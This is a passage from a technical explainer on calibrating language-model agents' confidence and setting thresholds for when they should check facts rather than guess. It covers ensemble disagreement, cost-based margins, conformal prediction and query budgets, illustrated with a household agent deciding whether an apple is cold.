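| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 40 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.072 |

The ECE is 0.112, and most of it comes from the last row, which also matters most for the gate. A guess there wastes 2.5 steps on average, while the predictions imply 0.7. A check takes 2 steps, so correcting the predictions would change the decision for 40 of the 100 apples.

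A low ECE doesn't make a predictor useful, since the one that gives 0.7 for every apple has an ECE of zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* also warns that ECE depends on the choice of bins and comes out too high in small samples. The paper recommends reporting it with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A lower Brier score is better, and better calibration and better ranking both reduce it. In the ten-apple example, the constant 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.21. The predictor with perfect ranking has a score of 0.27 before correction and could reach 0 afterwards.

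### The same threshold before and after

*Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) shows how much calibration changes a gate's decisions, though it uses a single model's stated confidence rather than an ensemble. Three models answered questions that require facts from several documents. The gate accepted an answer if the model's confidence was at least 0.7. Otherwise it retrieved more documents, up to three times, and then gave up. Chhikara recorded every answer in advance and replayed them all through the gate with the raw confidence and with an isotonic correction, so nothing else differed.

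Before any retrieval, the correction reduced the ECE from between 25.5 and 44.2 percentage points to between 2.0 and 2.5. With the threshold still at 0.7, the accuracy of accepted answers rose by 16 to 41 points across the three models and two question sets, but the gate accepted fewer answers. The largest drop was for Mistral Small 4 on MuSiQue, where the share of questions with an accepted answer fell from 99.7% to 7.3%. The share of all questions answered correctly rose by 4 to 15 points on HotpotQA and fell by 3 to 17 points on MuSiQue, where the models were less accurate. This measure disadvantages a gate that accepts few answers, because giving up earned no more credit than a wrong answer.

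In that case only 45.5% of the accepted answers were right, although about 70% should be right at a threshold of 0.7 on calibrated confidence. Chhikara had fitted one correction per model, using both question sets together and only the answers given before any retrieval. By the third retrieval, all three models' corrected confidence was less well calibrated than their raw confidence. A correction fitted before the household agent has opened any doors may also fail once the agent has seen half the kitchen, so the designer should test it at several stages of a task and fit separate corrections if necessary.

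### Turning σ into an error rate

Calibrating σ means finding out how often predictions with a given σ are wrong. The designer sorts the recorded predictions by σ and counts the errors in each bin, where an error means that the answer the corrected μ favoured was false. With 400 invented predictions:

| σ | Predictions | Errors | Error rate | Steps wasted per guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 0.6 |
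| 0.05 to 0.15 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 1.5 |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 60 | 18 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Above 0.25 | 40 | 18 | 45% | 4.5 |

These figures are in the same units as the cost of a check. They apply only to the ensemble that produced them, because different adapters, paraphrases or models would give a different spread.

The rise in errors does not yet prove that σ is useful, because σ and μ carry some of the same information. The variance σ² cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), so a σ of 0.3 is possible only if μ is between 0.1 and 0.9. Predictions with a high σ therefore tend to be less confident, and the gate could measure that from μ alone.

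The better test compares predictions with nearly the same corrected μ. Suppose 100 predictions have a corrected μ of about 0.9 and 10 of them are wrong, as expected. If the 70 with low σ include 3 of the errors, their error rate is 4%, while the 30 with higher σ have an error rate of 23%. The agent should check those 30 facts even though μ is perfectly calibrated. If the error rate were 10% in both groups, the gate could ignore σ. This test needs plenty of data, because with 7 errors in 30 predictions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 41%.

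### How well calibrated are agents over many steps?

Most recent studies of agents measure an agent's confidence that it will succeed at a whole task, rather than its confidence in a single fact, such as whether an apple is cold. That confidence also usually comes from one model rather than an ensemble. The studies still help show whether a language model's confidence remains meaningful over many steps.

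Language-model agents are often overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their probability of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted 77% success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated space. The models judged the outcome more accurately after finishing than before starting, but they also became more confident, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was still between 9.2% and 35.4%.

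Ranking is often poor too. Oh and colleagues tested token probabilities and stated confidence on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Across two models, the AUROC for predicting success ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

A broader comparison by Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, covered five models and 478 tasks, from τ²-bench and from another test of agents that use software tools. For each task they recorded one run in which the model always chose its most likely next word, and three more with some randomness. They then tested how well different scores predicted the success of the first run:

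| Source of the score | Average AUROC of the best version |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.63 |
| The model's judgement of its own run | 0.69 |
| Agreement between runs on the actions taken | 0.71 |
| Agreement between runs on the final message | 0.60 |
| Agreement between runs on the outcome, judged by another model | 0.69 |

Agreement between runs is the closest of these to ensemble disagreement, although all the runs come from one model. The averages overstate the performance of methods with several versions, because they use the best version for each model and task set. No method was reliable across all models and task sets. Token probabilities did worse than chance in 91 of 240 combinations of score, model and task set. The ECE of the models' judgements of their own runs ranged from 0.05 to 0.56, so a correction fitted for one model or kind of task could be badly wrong for another.

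Averaging over all steps can also hide a change in calibration during the run. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for articles, in at most six steps. At every step it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. At the first step, the average stated probability was 49%, and 66% of the final answers were right. Only 15 runs reached the sixth step, where the average stated probability was 45% but only 13% of the final answers were right. The agent's confidence had hardly changed, although most of the runs that lasted this long were going badly.

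An isotonic correction fitted to all the steps together reduced the ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. The overall improvement was also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the remaining ECE extended to 0.133 when the researchers accounted for chance variation in the 300 runs used to fit the correction.

Training can improve calibration without improving ranking much. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on ALFWorld and rewarded it at each step for stating a confidence close to the eventual outcome. Four versions of the training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Most of this improvement came from the model learning that it usually failed. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, so always stating 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored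 between 0.044 and 0.054. The AUROC over the first three steps rose less, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, as the agents got better at recognising which tasks they would fail.

### A coding agent that learns when to trust its forecasts

A gate needs forecasts of single facts and actions. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents to make them. Before each action, the agent predicts whether the test it is about to run will pass and whether the command will finish without an error. It also writes "trust" or "abstain". The program then runs the action and compares the result with the forecast.

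When the test gives a clear result, the agent gains 0.05 for trusting a correct forecast of a command that finishes cleanly, and loses 0.0625 for trusting a wrong forecast. Abstaining costs 0.02. If q is the probability that the forecast is right, trusting earns on average

0.05q − 0.0625(1 − q)

The expected reward for guessing is positive when q, the probability that the guess is right, is above 56%, and it is higher than the reward for abstaining when q is above 38%. The household agent needs to be right 80% of the time before a guess is worthwhile, so it could not use these trust decisions as they are. With rewards of 0 for a right guess, −10 for a wrong one and −2 for abstaining, guessing would be better than abstaining only when q is above 80%.

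During training, the share of correct forecasts by the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 44% to 69%. The agents began to trust their forecasts twice as often, the accuracy of trusted forecasts rose above 56%, and the agents came to abstain mainly on steps that remained uncertain. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the largest agent solved 57.2%, against 51.0% for a similar agent trained without forecasts. These results show that a single model can learn from penalties to make useful decisions about when to trust its forecasts. They don't show that its probabilities are calibrated, because the model only chooses between trusting a forecast and abstaining.

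Unlike most gates, *ANTE* detects mistakes in trusted forecasts as well as doubtful ones, because the action runs even when the agent trusts its forecast.

### The errors a working gate hides

When a gate replaces some queries with guesses, the agent finds out the truth mainly about the facts it queries, which are the uncertain ones. Suppose a household agent predicts 1,000 facts, queries 300 of them, finds that 90 of those predictions were wrong, and relies on its guesses for the other 700. Its query record would be the same whether 2% of those guesses were wrong (14 errors) or 10% (70 errors).

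Task failures reveal only some wrong guesses. An agent that leaves a warm apple in the microwave fails its task, but one that cools a cold apple again still completes it, and nobody notices the 10 wasted steps. A designer who sees few errors among confident guesses may then loosen the gate, which hides more errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives the general advice that when a score controls an agent, researchers should evaluate the score with that control switched off or correct for the selection.

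In a simulator, the designer can read the true state of every object without the agent having to query it. In a live environment, the designer can use *random audits*, in which the agent occasionally queries a fact that the gate would have let it guess. The audits must be chosen at random so that the audited guesses are typical of all guesses. Each check must happen at the time of the guess because the state can change afterward, as when an apple left on the counter warms up. If the agent audits one guess in 20, each audited guess should count 20 times when the designer combines audits with ordinary queries to refit a correction, because it represents 20 guesses.

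The number of audits depends on which error rates the designer needs to tell apart. If the true error rate is p, the probability of at most c errors in n audits is

P = Σⱼ₌₀ᶜ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. Suppose that a predictor passes if it makes at most c errors, and that one with an error rate of 10% should pass no more than 5% of the time:

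| Audits (n) | Errors allowed (c) | Chance of passing at a 10% error rate | Chance of failing at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 44% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 12% |
| 89 | 4 | 5.0% | 3.3% |

With 29 audits, a predictor with a 2% error rate would fail almost half the time. Keeping both kinds of mistake to 5% or less takes 89 audits. At 2 steps each, these take the household agent 178 steps, and if it audits one guess in 20, it must make 1,780 guesses. The calculation treats errors as independent. If they cluster in certain kitchens, the designer needs more audits, spread over more kitchens.

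This much precision is unnecessary for the apple. Guessing is worthwhile at either error rate because both are below 20%, and 14 audits without an error are enough to rule out a rate of 20% or more with 95% confidence. If a mistake wasted 50 steps, a guess would waste an average of 1 step at an error rate of 2% and 5 steps at 10%. The agent should then guess at 2% and check at 10%, and the 89 audits would show which rate applies.

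## Setting the ambiguity margin and the uncertainty threshold

A gate can apply one test to the mean prediction μ and another to the ensemble uncertainty σ. The agent queries the environment if

|μ − 0.5| < ε  or  σ > τ

The agent checks the environment when the ensemble's mean prediction μ is within the *ambiguity margin* ε of 0.5, or when disagreement among the ensemble members exceeds the *uncertainty threshold* τ. Otherwise it guesses "yes" if μ is at least 0.5 and "no" if not. Qu used this rule in the household planner, with a fixed ε and a τ chosen on a validation set, but did not report either value. A designer can calculate ε from the penalties for a query and a mistake. No such formula exists for τ, and for some agents the disagreement test only wastes steps.

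### Calculating the margin from costs

Suppose a query costs c steps and a wrong guess wastes L steps. The agent always guesses the likelier answer, so it is wrong with probability min(μ, 1 − μ), and a guess wastes L × min(μ, 1 − μ) steps on average. It should therefore guess only if

min(μ, 1 − μ) ≤ c / L

which is the same as keeping μ at least this far from 0.5:

ε = 0.5 − c / L

For the apple, c is 2 and L is 10, so ε is 0.3. The agent guesses "cold" if μ is 0.8 or more, guesses "not cold" if μ is 0.2 or less, and checks if μ is in between. If a mistake wasted 50 steps, ε would be 0.46 and the agent would need to be 96% sure. If a mistake wasted only 4 steps, ε would be zero and the agent would never check, because even a random guess would waste only 2 steps on average. Both c and L differ from fact to fact, so ε should too. For example, a cupboard next to the agent takes fewer steps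 to check than one at the other end of the house.

The formula holds only if a query always gives the right answer. If the thermometer is wrong with probability e, the expected loss from a query is c + eL, and the margin ε shrinks to 0.5 − c/L − e. An error rate of one in twenty would reduce ε from 0.3 to 0.25.

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published on the tradeoff between errors and rejected cases in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for yes/no predictions. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, the program should answer "yes" above 1 − c, "no" below c, and abstain in between. According to the paper, the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. If c is 0.2, the program answers "yes" whether the probability of "yes" is 0.88 or 0.96. The household agent's predictions therefore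 need to be well calibrated mainly around 0.2 and 0.8, and even there small errors do little harm. If the true probability is 0.75 and the agent guesses "yes" instead of checking, it wastes 2.5 steps on average, only half a step more than a check takes.

One kind of mistake is often worse than the other. If a false "yes" wastes L_yes steps and a false "no" wastes L_no, the agent should

- guess "yes" if μ ≥ 1 − c / L_yes
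- guess "no" if μ ≤ c / L_no
- query if μ is in between.

Suppose the agent wouldn't notice a warm apple in the microwave and would fail its task, which the designer counts as a loss of 40 steps, while an unnecessary trip to the fridge still wastes 10. The agent should then guess "cold" only if μ is at least 0.95, but it can still guess "not cold" if μ is at most 0.2. The range in which it should check is no longer centred on 0.5, so a single ε cannot describe it. *MLE-World* also has separate thresholds for predicted success and predicted failure. If a check takes so many steps that the two guessing ranges overlap, the agent should never check and should give whichever answer has the lower expected loss.

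### Both tests on three facts

With an ε of 0.3 and a τ of 0.15, the gate makes these decisions about the three kitchens in which five members estimated the probability that the apple is cold:

| Fact | μ | Distance from 0.5 | σ | Steps a guess wastes on average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.014 | 5.0 | Query, because μ is ambiguous |
| B | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.014 | 0.4 | Guess "cold" |
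| C | 0.866 | 0.366 | 0.233 | 1.34 | Query, because the members disagree |

The designer has to consider ε when choosing τ. Since σ² is at most μ(1 − μ), σ cannot exceed 0.4 when μ is 0.8 or higher, so a τ of 0.4 or more would add no queries to those the ambiguity test already triggers. If the members return only yes/no votes, a τ of 0.15 has the same effect as raising ε to 0.477. With five voters, the agent could then guess only when all five agreed.

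### Why disagreement drops out of a single decision

The decision about fact C looks wrong, because a check takes 0.66 steps more than a guess wastes on average.

Suppose one of the five members has the right probability, and each is equally likely to be that one. The chance that "cold" is wrong is then the average of the members' own estimates of that chance:

(1/5) × Σₖ (1 − pₖ) = 1 − μ

The spread σ does not affect the expected number of wasted steps, which is proportional to the probability of a mistake. If all five members had predicted 0.866, σ would be 0 and the guess would still waste 1.34 steps on average. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) derives the general result that a predictor minimising its expected loss should abstain when its total uncertainty is too high. If every mistake has the same loss, total uncertainty is one minus the probability of the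 most likely answer, which is min(μ, 1 − μ) for a yes/no fact.

Franc and Paplham get a different rule when the goal is to minimise *regret*, the extra cost of the agent's guess compared with the guess of a predictor that knew the true probabilities. If every mistake wastes L steps, the expected regret is

L × [ (1/K) × Σₖ max(pₖ, 1 − pₖ) − max(μ, 1 − μ) ]

For C, the expected regret is 10 × (0.906 − 0.866), or 0.4 steps. For A it is 0.12 steps and for B it is zero. It is zero whenever all members are on the same side of 0.5, however far apart they are, because learning which one was right wouldn't change the guess. If the loss is the squared error of the probability instead, the expected regret is exactly σ². A threshold on σ is therefore the ideal test for an agent that is scored on squared error and wants to do as well as a perfect predictor. The household agent's loss is measured in steps,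 and in the ten-cupboard example its regret is zero even though it should look.

A designer might want to limit both the average cost of mistakes and the average regret. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, proved that even then the best gate does not use two separate tests. It adds the two kinds of uncertainty and compares the sum with one threshold:

query if (1 − λ) × A + λ × E > t

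Here A is the aleatoric part, E is the epistemic part, and λ is between 0.5 and 1. With squared error, E is σ² and A is μ(1 − μ) − σ². If λ is 0.75 and t is 0.04, then when all members give the same probability, it must still reach 0.8 before the agent guesses. But a fact with a μ of 0.81 and a σ of 0.14, which narrowly passes both of Qu's tests, scores 0.048 and triggers a query. If four members give 0.99 and one gives 0.59, σ is 0.16 and the two-test rule triggers a query, whereas the weighted sum is 0.033, so the agent guesses.

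The proof uses the true values of A and E, which a real gate has to estimate. Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 estimation methods on images that many people had labelled, using the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. On most datasets, total cost and regret ranked the images too similarly to tell whether separate estimates help. On the two datasets where the rankings clearly differed, the best weighted sum of a method's estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal gate than its best single estimate. The tests used image classifiers, not language models, but the results suggest that adding σ to a good estimate of total uncertainty may gain little.

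### What can still justify a threshold on σ

The argument that σ drops out treats the members as samples from a distribution over possible truths, each equally likely to be correct. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that independently trained models are not such samples, so their average need not be the right probability. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combined several language models' answers using a statistical model fitted without access to the correct answers. The statistical model's average confidence in the top answer was 99.1%, but only 76.9% of those answers were right. Such errors also undermine the cost formula. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls the rule inappropriate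 for confidence scores estimated from data.

τ is still useful if recalibrated predictions with the same μ are wrong more often where the members disagree. Instead of comparing groups of such predictions, the designer can fit the probability of a wrong guess, r, to both μ and σ:

log [ r / (1 − r) ] = a − b × log [ m / (1 − m) ] + d × σ

Here m is the larger of μ and 1 − μ, and a, b and d come from recorded predictions with known answers. If d is close to zero, the gate can omit σ. If d is clearly positive, the agent should query whenever r is above c/L. With invented values of 0 for a, 1 for b and 4 for d, r is 28% for fact C. A guess would waste 2.8 steps on average, so the agent should check. This test replaces both ε and τ, and it allows more disagreement when μ is further from 0.5. With the same values, it allows a σ of up to 0.09 when μ is 0.85 and up to 0.20 when μ is 0.9.

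Disagreement is more useful when one model makes the guess and others only check it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model, and uses high improbability as a reason to abstain or to call a stronger model. This adds new information because the first model's confidence doesn't include the second model's prediction, whereas an ensemble's μ already includes every member's prediction.

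A query can also improve later predictions. Suppose the agent checks the apple in C and finds it warm. The fifth member gave this a probability of 0.60 and the others gave it 0.01 to 0.03, so if all five were equally credible before, the fifth now has 90% of the credibility. For the next apple of this kind, the reweighted mean probability of "cold" falls from 0.866 to 0.46, and the agent should check instead of guessing "cold", which saves 3.4 steps on average. The chance of finding a warm apple is 0.134, so the first check saves an expected 0.46 steps for every similar apple that follows. Two such apples are enough to offset the extra 0.66 steps. If all members had assigned "cold" a probability of 0.866, the check would not have changed their relative credibility.

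This only works if something updates the predictors or their weights, and if the agent wouldn't have found out anyway. An agent that guesses "cold" and then discovers a warm apple in the microwave learns the same thing, but only after acting on a wrong guess. Regret is also a poor guide to which answers would improve the predictors most. Paplhám and colleagues chose training labels by the true regret, which no real system could know, and on most of their datasets this did no better than choosing at random. The value of a label depends on how it changes the predictions for all other inputs.

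The user may also care more about bad outcomes than averages. If the agent guesses "cold" for ten apples like the one in C, it wastes 13.4 steps on average, the same as if all members gave 0.866. But in C there is a one-in-five chance that the fifth member is right about all ten, and the expected waste is then 60 steps. A cautious user could reasonably have the agent check some apples to avoid this.

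Even then, σ is awkward to use because it depends on the size of the ensemble. If one member out of five differs from the rest by a gap g, σ is 0.4g, but if one out of 20 does, σ is only 0.22g. The disagreement in C would give a σ of 0.127 in the larger ensemble and would no longer trigger a query. A user who wants protection against the worst case should let the agent guess "cold" only if every member gives that answer a probability of at least 0.8. However, a single poor member can then trigger a query about every fact.

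### Choosing τ from recorded predictions

If the designer keeps a separate τ, it has to come from data. Suppose the 400 predictions used earlier to turn σ into an error rate have all passed the ambiguity test. These are the results at different values of τ, with 2 steps for each query and 10 for each mistake:

| τ | Guesses | Wrong guesses | Error rate among guesses | Share queried | Total steps |
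|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 50% | 520 |
| 0.15 | 300 | 27 | 9% | 25% | 470 |
| 0.25 | 360 | 45 | 12.5% | 10% | 530 |
| None | 400 | 63 | 15.8% | 0% | 630 |

A *validation sweep* tries each value of τ and keeps the one with the lowest total, here 0.15. The sweep should include the option of no threshold, which would have the lowest total if σ were useless. The result also depends on chance. Raising τ from 0.05 to 0.15 adds 100 guesses, 15 of them wrong. The true error rate for such predictions could be between 9% and 23%, and the agent should check them if the rate is above 20%. The designer should test the chosen value on separate tasks, as with a calibration correction.

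A sweep can set the two thresholds on μ in the same way. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that picks two thresholds to minimise the total cost on recorded data, and reports that it did better than Chow's rule on real datasets. This is expected if the estimated probabilities are inexact.

If the designer can't measure the harm of a mistake in steps, a *target error rate* may be easier to set. With a target of 10%, the largest τ in the table that qualifies is 0.15. If c/L is known, the designer should stop raising τ when the error rate of the guesses that a higher τ would add reaches c/L. Using c/L as the target for the average error rate would allow too many guesses. A 20% target, for example, would let the agent guess every time, since the overall error rate is only 15.8%. Guessing where σ is between 0.15 and 0.25 wastes 3 steps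 each time, but the many safe guesses keep the average low.

A *target query rate* suits an agent that can make only a limited number of checks, for example because a person has to answer each one. If the agent can query 10% of these facts, τ is 0.25. This target doesn't account for how many guesses are wrong, and with a fixed τ the query rate will rise above 10% when the agent moves to an unfamiliar kitchen where the members disagree more often.

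### Conformal thresholds

*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold with a mathematical guarantee that the error rate stays below a chosen level. The designer picks a permitted error rate α and collects N facts with known answers. For each fact, the score is one minus the probability that the predictor gave to the true answer. The designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold q to the score at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new fact, the program keeps every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one answer remains, the agent guesses it. Otherwise, it queries the environment.

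For example, with 99 facts and an α of 10%, q is the 90th score. If that score is 0.72, the program keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.28. It keeps both "yes" and "no" when μ is between 0.28 and 0.72, so the agent queries in that range. For yes/no facts, conformal prediction is therefore another way to choose ε, based on an error target instead of costs. In this example, ε is 0.22. Conformal prediction can also include σ if the score subtracts a fixed multiple of σ. The program then keeps more answers when the members disagree, so the ambiguity margin widens.

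The true answer is guaranteed to be among those kept at least 1 − α of the time. This holds however inaccurate the predictor is, but the rate applies to all facts taken together, not to the guesses alone. If α is 10% and the agent queries 60 of 100 facts, all ten permitted errors could fall among the 40 it guesses. A quarter of the guesses would then be wrong, which is too many for the household agent.

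Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this method to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In their system, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The conformal test then uses the model's probabilities for the five answer letters to rule out options. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose. A plan with several steps is scored by its least confident correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan. Labelling 400 examples took at most about four hours and let Ren and colleagues set the threshold so that the success target holds with 99% confidence.

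KnowNo came closest to its success targets in simulation and needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods without a guarantee. With KnowNo, a poor predictor leads to more queries rather than more mistakes. GPT-3.5, a weaker model biased towards certain answer letters, still reached the guaranteed success rate on kitchen tasks, but would have asked for help 86% of the time, compared with 67% for the main model.

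Ren and colleagues also compared KnowNo with a true ensemble, which they made by prompting the model 20 times with different examples and counting the answers. The ensemble achieved high success with little help when the target was not too strict. But it took 20 times as much computation, and in some cases the correct option was not among the 20 answers, so its estimated probability was zero. KnowNo's own results come from a single model's probabilities and do not test σ.

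*CoFineLLM* (2025) includes the conformal step in the planner's training, so that fewer options remain and the robot asks for help less often. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, other successors separate ambiguous instructions from difficult ones.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the new facts must come from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) warns that the guarantee can weaken sharply when topics or prompts change. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to recorded examples that resemble the new prompt. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this weighting kept the true answer more reliably than the standard method when the subjects changed. The method needs some recorded examples similar to the new case, so a completely new kind of kitchen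 would remain a problem.

Exchangeability can fail even if the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) set thresholds using language models that answered alone, then showed the models unanimous wrong answers from other models. The share of cases in which the thresholds kept the true answer fell from 90% to 74%. Ensemble members should therefore answer without seeing each other's predictions, both when the designer sets the threshold and when the agent uses it.

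### Calibrate-Then-Act

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) is the clearest test of weighing calibrated confidence against costs. It gives a language model calibrated probabilities and the cost of checking, then lets the model choose what to do. The probabilities come from one model's confidence or a separate small predictor, not an ensemble, so the paper can support a cost-based margin but not a threshold on σ.

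They started with a puzzle in which one of several boxes contains a prize. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its final reward by a discount γ, or commit to one and end the game. A γ of 0.2 means that a single check costs 80% of the reward. The basic rule is to commit if the likeliest box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box. The exact rule compares q, the probability of the likeliest box, with the value of checking it:

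γ × [ q + (1 − q) × V ]

where V is the value of playing on with the remaining boxes if this one is empty. With two boxes, V is 1, because an empty box reveals where the prize is, and the threshold is exactly γ. With more boxes, V can be lower and the agent should sometimes commit earlier. For three equally likely boxes and a γ of 0.4, committing is worth 0.33 and checking is worth 0.4 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5), or 0.27. The agent should commit even though 0.33 is below γ.

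Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 100 puzzles with three boxes. When it knew the probabilities and could reason before answering, its actions matched the optimal policy in 94% of puzzles, so even a small model can usually apply the rule under those conditions. The match was 20% when it had the probabilities but couldn't reason first, and 23% when it didn't have the probabilities. The gap between 94% and 23% isn't evidence of poor reasoning, because an agent that doesn't know the probabilities can follow the optimal policy only by luck.

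In a more realistic test, the same model answered 1,000 questions about obscure facts from the PopQA dataset. It could retrieve a document before answering, but the reward for a correct answer was then multiplied by a discount factor, γ. The model should retrieve if γ times its accuracy after retrieval is at least its chance of being right without retrieval. Ding and colleagues asked the model for its confidence and corrected this with isotonic regression, which reduced the expected calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029.

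| Strategy | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides, without calibrated confidence | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides, with calibrated confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The large improvement in calibration raised the reward by only 0.010, which may be due to chance with only 1,000 questions. The agent did adapt better to the retrieval penalty, retrieving more when it was low and less when it was high. One likely reason for the small gain is that, for many of the corrected decisions, either choice gives nearly the same reward.

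A coding task gave a similar result. The agent had to read a data file whose format it could only guess from the filename. It could test its assumptions about the format or run its code directly, and each action carried a reward penalty. After reinforcement learning, an agent without explicit probabilities always tested before running any code, whatever the penalties. An agent trained with probabilities from a small predictor adapted to the penalties and earned an average reward of 0.268, against 0.259 for the agent without them. The difference was statistically significant when the penalty for running code was relatively low, but not when it was high.

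Ding and colleagues then made the probabilities worse. The average reward fell to 0.251 when the predictor assigned equal probability to every format, and to 0.203 when it assigned 95% confidence to wrong formats. The second figure is well below the reward of the agent trained without probabilities.

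## Spending a limited number of queries

The cost formula for the ambiguity margin applies to one fact at a time and assumes no limit on checks. Under a query budget, checking one fact can mean having to guess about another. A step limit can have the same effect even without a query budget, because checks and task actions both count toward it. The agent therefore has to decide which facts are most worth checking.

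### Ranking facts by the steps a query saves

If a mistake wastes L steps, a query that always gives the right answer avoids an expected loss of L × min(μ, 1 − μ). It takes c steps, so its net benefit is

b = L × min(μ, 1 − μ) − c

The agent should query the fact with the highest b first, and stop when it runs out of queries or when no remaining fact has a positive b. Suppose the household agent has to act on all three apples, A, B and C, and has one query left:

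| Fact | μ | σ | Steps a query avoids | Steps a query takes | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.014 | 5.0 | 2 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.014 | 0.4 | 2 | −1.6 |
| C | 0.866 | 0.233 | 1.34 | 2 | −0.66 |

The agent should use its query on A. It should leave any extra queries unused, because checking either B or C has a negative net benefit. Checking A and guessing about the other two apples takes 3.74 steps on average.

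The two-test gate that Qu uses can do much worse. With an ε of 0.3 and a τ of 0.15, both A and C trigger a query, so the agent checks whichever it meets first. If that is C, the agent has to guess about A, and the expected total rises to 7.4 steps. If the agent ranks the facts by σ, it always chooses C over A. Checking C would also show which ensemble members to trust about similar apples, but with two such apples to come, this would raise C's net benefit by only 0.92 steps, to 0.26, still far below A's.

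### A price on scarce queries

An agent usually meets facts one at a time and has to decide about each before it knows what comes next. The simplest way to make it save queries for better uses is to add a price λ to the cost of each one. The agent then queries only if the loss avoided is more than c + λ, and the ambiguity margin shrinks to

ε = 0.5 − (c + λ) / L

For the apple, a λ of 2 reduces ε from 0.3 to 0.1. The agent now guesses unless μ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

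If a fourth apple, D, has a μ of 0.65, a guess about it wastes 3.5 steps on average, so a query has a net benefit of 1.5 steps. If the agent must act on both A and D but has only one query, any λ between 1.5 and 3 makes it check A and guess about D. For A, B and C alone, λ can be zero, because only A is worth a query. *CLAUSE* (2025), which trains agents to search networks of facts, interprets λ as the gain from one more unit of budget. With A and D, a second query would save another 1.5 steps.

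*UtilityBench* (2026) proves for a related problem, a shared limit on unnecessary refusals, that the limit is equivalent to a fixed penalty on each refusal if some decisions can be random. For example, if ten apples all have a μ of 0.5 and the agent can check only five, no fixed penalty per query separates them, so the agent has to choose five at random. A fixed penalty also keeps only the average number of queries within budget, so the program must still count queries if the cap is strict.

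With a strict cap, the best price depends on how many facts are still to come. Suppose that the agent has one query left and that each future fact is equally likely to resemble A, B or D. If n more facts will follow the current one, the value of saving the query is

λₙ = average of max(b, λₙ₋₁)

with λ₀ = 0. If one more fact will follow, λ is (3 + 0 + 1.5)/3, or 1.5 steps. It rises to 2 with two more facts and to 2.33 with three. The agent should therefore guess about a fact like D early in the task but check it if it comes last.

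When queries use different amounts of the budget, the penalty for querying should apply to each unit used. Suppose the agent can use 6 steps for checks. One fact takes 5 steps to check and has a net benefit of 4, while two others take 2 steps each and have a net benefit of 3 each. Checking the first leaves too few steps for either of the others, while checking the other two gives a total net benefit of 6. The agent should therefore compare the benefit per step, which is 0.8 for the first fact and 1.5 for each of the others. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to several resources. For each resource, it multiplies the amount an action uses by a penalty per unit and subtracts the result from the action's expected gain.

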